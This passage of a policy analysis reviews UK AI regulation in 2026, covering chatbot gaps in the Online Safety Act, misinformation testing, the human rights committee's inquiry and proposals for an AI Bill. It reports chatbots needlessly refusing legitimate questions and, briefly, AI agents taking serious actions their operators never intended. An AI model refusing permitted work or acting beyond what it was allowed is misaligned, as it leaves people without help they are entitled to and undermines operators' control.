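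Parliament did create some offences immediately. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes new crimes of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. It also describes a duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The law firm concluded that, for chatbots in general, the Act "only lays the groundwork".

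Ministers had until 31 December 2026 to lay either draft regulations or the progress report before Parliament. In October, Rough found that they had not yet used the power. In June they had said that under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and that other chat apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport promised in its *Fact sheet* (2026) that the first regulations on children's online safety would come by the end of the year, with the changes to follow in spring 2027.

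New duties will help only if Ofcom uses them. On 3 November, several people who had shaped the Online Safety Act told a Lords committee that the regulator was too cautious. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, said Ofcom's codes concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions. If she is right, ministers who want Ofcom to regulate chatbots will have to spell out what it should require. These witnesses were defending their own work, as Wright admitted, and Woods added that enforcement had only just begun.

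### Who deals with lawful falsehoods

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee looked into misinformation after the riots of summer 2024, when false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport spread online. It concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to those claims even if it had been fully in force. *GenAI should face same safety legislation as other online firms* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) reported that the committee called in July 2025 for generative AI platforms to face the same safety legislation as other online services.

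The government refused. The committee's chair later told the Commons that ministers and Ofcom had given her inquiry conflicting evidence about whether the Act covered generative AI at all (Westminster Brief's *Online safety* reproduces the exchange). The minister replied that it covered chatbots with live search or contact between users, and that the government was still reviewing the rest. This described the law correctly but left out the chatbots she was worried about. After the Grok images had made the gap hard to ignore, the government conceded part of what the committee had wanted with its promise of February 2026.

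Even full acceptance would have left most misinformation unregulated. A chatbot with the same duties as Facebook would have to guard against illegal content, but Facebook has no duty to remove lawful but mistaken posts by adults. There is good reason for that limit, since a regulator with power over lawful falsehoods would have to decide what was true during an election or an epidemic, when the evidence is often incomplete and the government may have an interest in the answer.

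Measuring falsehoods is less dangerous than removing them. The culture department is responsible for policy on misinformation, but nobody has a clear duty to test how often chatbots mislead people. The Institute has come closest to doing this, since its experiments on political persuasion also measured how accurate the models' claims were. Full Fact's complaint about a downgrade of ethics in February 2025 therefore looks less justified on misinformation than on bias. But the Institute chose to do that research and could stop at any time.

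A regular test could begin with questions that have official answers. Before each election, testers might ask every popular chatbot when voter registration closes, which identity documents polling stations accept, and how to apply for a postal vote. They could then publish the share of wrong answers for each product. The Electoral Commission already publishes the correct answers, so nobody would have to settle a political dispute. Answers about whether immigration lowers wages would be much harder to score, because economists disagree and the wording of the question matters.

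### How rules on harmful content can suppress lawful speech

Woodhouse notes that some critics think the Online Safety Act threatens freedom of expression and privacy, while others think it does too little about AI. The Act requires services to consider freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, and to accept complaints from people whose posts they remove. But a platform that leaves up illegal material risks a very large fine, while deleting a lawful post usually risks only annoying a user, whose complaint Ofcom cannot resolve.

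Automated detection makes the problem worse, because illegal posts are rare. Suppose people upload a million images, of which 100 are illegal, and a detector catches 95 of those but wrongly flags one in every thousand lawful images. It will flag about 1,000 lawful images, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. A platform can have people check the flags, but checking is slow and expensive, and a nervous company may delete every flagged image instead.

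Ministers are encouraging more of this detection. On 16 November, Murray (2026) laid before Parliament a new code on proactive technology and changes to four others (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). They recommend that some services compare uploads with a database of known child abuse images (hash matching). This produces few mistakes but can't recognise an image that AI has just made, so the codes also recommend technology that looks for abuse images nobody has identified before. That technology is useful against AI fakes but more likely to flag an innocent family photograph. Few people would object to that trade-off when the target is child abuse. It would be much more troubling if a platform used the same technology to look for hateful or extremist opinions, because software is bad at telling a racist post from one that quotes it to condemn it.

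Chatbots can also limit speech by refusing to discuss sensitive subjects. A refusal doesn't delete anybody's words, and the user can try another model. The developer also has a reasonable claim to decide what its product will write. But if millions of people write and do research with a few models, and those models avoid the same subjects, the effect on public debate could be large even if no one broke a rule.

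### Whether a state body should assess what models say

The strongest argument for keeping the Institute out of this is that it works informally. When Ofcom fines a platform, it has to publish its reasons, and the company can appeal. The Institute has no such procedure, and it works privately with developers who want to stay on good terms with the government. Suppose its staff mentioned to a developer that a model was rather harsh about the government's asylum policy. The developer might soften the model's answers, and no court or newspaper would know that the state had influenced what millions of people read. Kyle's point that the Institute's staff are not politicians is therefore much stronger for political opinions than for bias against job applicants, where the Equality Act already defines which differences in treatment are unlawful.

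The Institute already influences what models will say, because its work on safeguards makes them refuse more requests about weapons and cyber-attacks. Hardly anyone objects, because the answers could help someone kill people. But stronger safeguards can also block legitimate questions from a chemistry student or a security engineer, and a tester who counts only the dangerous answers that get through will miss these refusals. The Institute could count wrongful refusals on the same subjects without becoming any more involved in politics than it already is.

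Britain also regulates political balance in broadcasting. Ofcom requires television and radio news to be duly impartial and publishes its decisions about complaints. It works under an Act of Parliament and at some distance from ministers. A chatbot is harder to judge than a news bulletin, because its answers differ from user to user and adapt to what each user has already said. Still, Ofcom's example suggests that having a public body examine political balance is less dangerous than having it do so secretly or on a minister's instructions.

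### Testing for political slant and needless refusals

The tests are fairly simple. A researcher can test for political slant by writing pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a speech for higher taxes and a speech for lower ones, and comparing how often the model refuses, how long its answers are and how many warnings it adds. If it refused 30 of 500 requests from the left (6%) and 90 of 500 from the right (18%), the gap would be too large to be due to chance. The researcher can test for needless refusals by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counting how many the model refuses.

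Interpreting the results takes more judgement. Two requests can look symmetrical even though the evidence for one side is stronger, so a model that puts more warnings on an essay denying climate change than on one accepting it may be accurate, not slanted. Somebody also has to decide where the political centre is, and it differs between Britain and the United States, where the developers of most leading models are based. A government that made this decision could present its own views as neutral. Publishing every prompt and answer would let critics check these choices, though developers could then train their models to pass the tests.

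Neither the Online Safety Act nor the Institute's research agenda gives anyone the job of running such tests. British universities have run some. In 2023, a team led from the University of East Anglia asked ChatGPT to answer political questions with no assigned role and then as supporters of different parties, and found that its ordinary answers were closest to those it gave as a Labour supporter. But developers replace their models every few months, so a single result soon goes out of date. The public would learn more from a university or an independent regulator that ran the same test on each new model and had secure funding to continue when the results displeased ministers.

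## Parliament's inquiry into who is responsible for AI harms

When MPs or peers ask who deals with the social harms of AI, ministers usually reply that existing laws and regulators already do. The Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining that claim and rejected it in September 2026. Its 12 members come equally from the Commons and the Lords, and half are Labour, so the government can't easily dismiss the findings as an attack by its opponents.

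The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry in July 2025, five months after Kyle renamed the Institute. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with academics, campaigners, lawyers, regulators, technology companies and finally Narayan, the AI minister. It focused on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy, meaning a practical way to challenge a decision and have it put right. The inquiry is therefore a good test of the government's claim about bias, but a weaker one of its claim about lawful falsehoods or chatbots that avoid certain subjects.

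### What witnesses said about the gaps

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had criticised the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, gave evidence in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reported his warning that no regulator covers recruitment and employment, or the administration of benefits and tax. Discrimination and data protection law apply in all these areas, so he presumably meant that none has its own regulator, as broadcasting has Ofcom. The equality commission can investigate an employer, but nobody has to examine a new hiring tool before applicants complain.

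He gave schools as another example. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said the education regulators have no explicit responsibility for technology in the classroom. If a school bought marking software that was unfair to pupils who speak English as a second language, school inspectors might never look at it.

Birtwistle did not expect the government's promised AI law to help much. Ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he thought it would be too narrow to deal with the effects of a system like ChatGPT. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he also pointed out that the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy did not mention human rights.

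Three national regulators gave evidence to the inquiry on 4 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 UK regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it. The witnesses asked for more money and closer co-operation, and warned that new legal powers would not be enough by themselves. The equality commission's budget has not risen since 2012, although prices have risen by more than 40% and the number of systems it might need to investigate has grown greatly.

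Not every witness thought bias was the most pressing problem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, urged the Joint Committee on Human Rights to separate "mundane issues" such as algorithmic bias from the dangers of future systems. Kyle had made a similar choice when he kept loss of control in the Institute's remit and dropped bias. It may be sensible for the government to send its best scientists to work on future dangers first, but it would still have to decide who should deal with problems such as bias.

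Some of the written evidence proposed ways to help victims win their cases. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposed compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof" for people who say an algorithm discriminated against them. The Equality Act already shifts the burden to an employer once a job applicant has shown facts that point to discrimination. Few rejected applicants could show such facts about software they can't inspect. An employer that had to prove from the outset that its software was fair would have a strong reason to test it, although a small firm with poor records might lose a case it deserved to win.

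### The minister and the missing analysis

Narayan was the last witness, on 25 February 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, attended as a guest and asked him about a regulatory gap analysis, which would list the harms AI can cause and check which law and regulator cover each one. Her committee's predecessor had requested one in 2023. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as Secretary of State, had since promised legislation to close any gaps.

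Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen a single analysis of the gaps on AI. He said his department had instead looked at particular harms, which was how it found, for example, that some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act. Onwurah asked whether every regulator had reviewed its own coverage. Narayan said he couldn't answer for regulators outside his department, and offered to write to her. When she suggested that he was confident about gaps within his department but not in other sectors, he replied, "I think that is right."

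That was a large concession, because his confidence did not extend to the main law against discrimination. His department was responsible for policy on data protection and online safety, but not on equality. Kyle had told Parliament a year earlier that the same department was dealing with bias.

Onwurah next asked who was responsible for ethical standards when officials use AI, for example to assess benefit claims. Narayan said each department was responsible for its own use, and the Government Digital Service wrote shared standards and a playbook. When she asked what powers the Service had to enforce them, he again offered to answer in writing, because another minister was in charge of the Service.

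Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative peer, asked what government buyers had learned from the bias in the DWP's fraud model. Narayan said that departments' standard contracts include mandatory clauses and checks on fairness, and that departments must enforce them properly. He could not remember whether the DWP model was AI or a simpler statistical formula, and did not know whether anyone had assessed how well the contracts worked.

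The minister for AI offered to write to the committee on at least half a dozen points in one afternoon. Lord Alton, who chaired the session, nevertheless praised his deep knowledge of his brief, and the transcript largely supports that. But his brief covered only part of the subject. He could not say whether the law on AI had gaps, because the answer depended on colleagues and regulators over whom he had no authority.

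Narayan's alternative to a full analysis was to listen to the public and campaign groups, review each set of rules regularly, and act when a problem appeared. This can work for harms people can see. Bereaved parents had met ministers to describe what their children found online, and the government had tightened the rules on suicide and self-harm content. The approach works much less well for bias in hiring, because applicants rarely discover it.

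### The case for regulating AI where it is used

Narayan defended the government's approach. He argued that an organisation's legal duties are the same whether it makes a decision with AI or with an older statistical method. He said ministers can write better rules when they start from a specific harm, and that rules that fix in advance where companies may use a new technology may not suit how it develops. He thought it reasonable for most regulators to step in after release, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the internet than a medicine.

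His point about older methods is good. An applicant rejected because of her age loses as much whether a crude formula or a language model rejects her. The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters, was not AI, so an AI regulator would have had no power over it.

Baroness Chakrabarti had pointed out that powerful AI products need no approval before they go on sale, which prompted the comparison with medicine. A drug trial tests one product for a stated purpose, whereas nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use its customers will find. But the comparison with the internet fits a dedicated hiring tool much less well, because such a tool has one purpose and a tester could check it with invented CVs before any employer bought it.

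Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system before anyone used it. Narayan gave the example of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which sets conditions for decisions that software makes alone. Companies must meet these conditions, but the conditions don't require anyone to check compliance beforehand. When Lord Murray asked how anyone monitored the safeguards in practice, Narayan said he would write to him.

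Acting after release also depends on victims being able to get redress. Narayan listed the courts, the ICO and Ofcom as routes to it. Lord Murray asked whether they could cope if AI harmed people on a very large scale. Narayan said he worried that offenders would automate faster than those trying to stop them, and mentioned a new fund to help regulators build AI skills. He would not comment on the capacity of the courts, which was another department's responsibility, but said the government needed to keep "a very close eye" on it.

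### What the committee concluded

The committee published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. It contains 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The committee found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but nobody co-ordinates their work. It asked for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator.

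The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also found that responsibility falls on the wrong people, because UK laws apply to AI mainly when someone uses it and so place duties on the user rather than the designer. The committee said developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

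A developer can use its contracts to shift liability to its customers. The contract can't stop a rejected applicant from suing the employer, but it can determine who finally pays. If a developer's standard terms make the customer responsible for complying with the law, a small employer may have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

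Applied to a hiring tool, the main proposals would work roughly like this:

| Stage | The law as the committee found it | What the committee proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds the model | It deals with the Institute only if it wants to | It must look for and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights |
| A vendor puts a high-risk tool on sale | No regulator can test it first or stop the sale | The vendor needs approval in advance |
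| An employer uses the tool | It must tell applicants mainly when software decides alone | It must say that it uses AI and explain what for |
| An applicant suspects bias | The applicant must work out which regulator or court to approach | One regulator takes up concerns about AI and can punish wrongdoing |

A system that decides who gets work would be an obvious candidate for the high-risk category, though the committee's announcement did not say that hiring tools would be included. Low-risk uses, such as planning a party, would have lighter duties. The committee also concluded that having a "human in the loop" does not in itself amount to meaningful human involvement. DWP and the Home Office had both defended biased systems by pointing to human decisions, so under this approach they would have to show that their staff catch mistakes.

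The bill would make some uses of AI illegal. The committee's examples were subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, and a public consultation would settle the details. The committee also wanted to ban very powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence, that risks causing widespread and very serious harm or escaping human control. This ban is far more ambitious than the other proposals because it would be a major political and economic decision, whereas telling job applicants about hiring software would cost little. By putting both in one bill, the committee may have made it easier for ministers to shelve the cheaper reform along with the ban.

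In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers promised a law covering developers of "the most powerful" models, so Rijo is only partly right to describe the AI Bill as already promised. A law limited to those developers would have left out DWP's fraud model and the police face-matching software. The committee's bill would cover both, and would also put into effect a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights that the UK has signed but not ratified. Narayan had told the committee that he saw no significant obstacle to carrying out the treaty, but that ministers were still deciding how far to extend its obligations to private companies.

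### The Institute's place in these plans

The committee noted that the Institute has no statutory power. It proposed a separate regulator that, unlike the Institute, would be independent of government. When it announced the report, it did not ask ministers to put bias back into the Institute's remit.

The government once planned to strengthen the Institute by putting it on a statutory footing, and told a Commons committee so while the body was still the AI Safety Institute, according to Radmore in *Government responds on governance of AI*. In October 2025, a peer asked whether the Institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described the Institute's research on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, crime and autonomous systems, but didn't mention social harms.

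Onwurah again raised the question of a statutory footing for the Institute in February 2026. Narayan replied that the Institute had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world, and that he saw no reason to change its design. That was a fair answer at the time, but it became weaker when the Institute temporarily lost that access in the autumn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that voluntary co-operation also doesn't guarantee action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

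The regulator in the human rights committee's plan would need people who can examine high-risk systems before it approves them. It could build its own laboratory, which would take years and compete with the Institute for scarce staff, or it could ask the Institute to run the tests. In that case, ministers would have to change the Institute's instructions, because a regulator can't approve a hiring tool without checking whether it is biased. The Institute would probably also need a legal right to see models, since companies would be less willing to co-operate with scientists whose findings could keep a product off the market.

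### Whether the UK needs a new regulator

In May 2024, a Commons committee said it was "right to work through existing regulators", but urged the next government to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the powers to be effective, in text reproduced by Wired-Gov. Three regulators gave evidence in 2026, and none could approve or forbid a new AI product, which largely met the committee's condition for legislating.

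But that evidence doesn't by itself justify a new body, because Parliament could give the missing powers to existing regulators, which know their own subjects. An AI regulator would need to understand medicine, policing, recruitment and schools, and would probably have to get much of that knowledge from those regulators. It could also add to the confusion the committee complained about. A company selling hiring software already answers to the ICO on data and may answer to the equality commission on discrimination. If a third body were involved, each might wait for another to act unless Parliament clearly divided the work.

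Regulators told the committee that a lack of resources was their greatest problem. The money needed to set up a new body could instead pay for engineers and lawyers at the equality commission. Ministers would be unwise to create a fourteenth regulator while the other 13 cannot afford to use the powers they have.

Companies would mainly worry about cost and delay. The committee tried to address this by reserving the heavier duties for high-risk systems. It also preferred to put broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can change a law. In a Lords debate in June, a peer also called for a law based on principles, and wanted businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Principles are more flexible, but a small firm may find a vague principle harder to follow than a precise rule, and much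 would depend on how quickly the regulator wrote its codes.

Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI regulation that was "fit for purpose", but the committee suggested the European Union's AI Act as a starting point for developers' duties. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and some might delay products in Britain rather than wait for approval. The UK could enforce conditions on companies that want to sell in the UK, but it would have much less control over a model that anyone can download.

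The case for a single body is stronger for co-ordinating regulators than for approving products. Each existing regulator covers its own area, but Narayan's evidence showed that nobody was responsible for checking whether those areas fit together. A small body could keep a public list of harms and the regulators responsible for them, direct complaints to the right place and report gaps to Parliament. It could do this without licensing products, and ministers could set it up while they argued about the rest of the bill. It would need to be independent of ministers because some of the gaps would be in government departments' own use of AI.

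### The government's response

The government had two months to reply to the report, until 14 November 2026, and missed the deadline. Three days later, ten organisations and experts wrote to Andy Burnham to complain. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) expresses their fear that the government's silence reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks" the human rights implications of AI. They wanted a bill with duties for developers as well as deployers, bans on uses incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator with enough money to do its job. One of the signatories reported in Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed with no commitments.

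Governments often reply late to committees, and Burnham had broken up the responsible department less than two months before the report came out. The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that ministers oppose the recommendations.

A week before the report, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had taken serious actions their operators never intended, including in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute itself. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. He said the government was examining how its institutions and rules needed to respond, and was still considering all potential interventions. He did not promise an AI Bill or rule one out.

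The facial recognition law that ministers announced on 4 November is the closest they have come to the committee's proposals. It amounts to prior approval and a regulator for one kind of AI. It also fits Narayan's preference for dealing with one harm at a time, so it doesn't suggest he has changed his mind about a general law.

Byrne's committee wants ministers to go further. On 18 November it proposed, among other things, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights, with remedies for people when a company breaches them. The committee was concerned mainly with the most advanced models, but the digital rights could also help people treated unfairly by simpler systems. Ministers will reply by mid-January 2027 if they keep to the usual two months.
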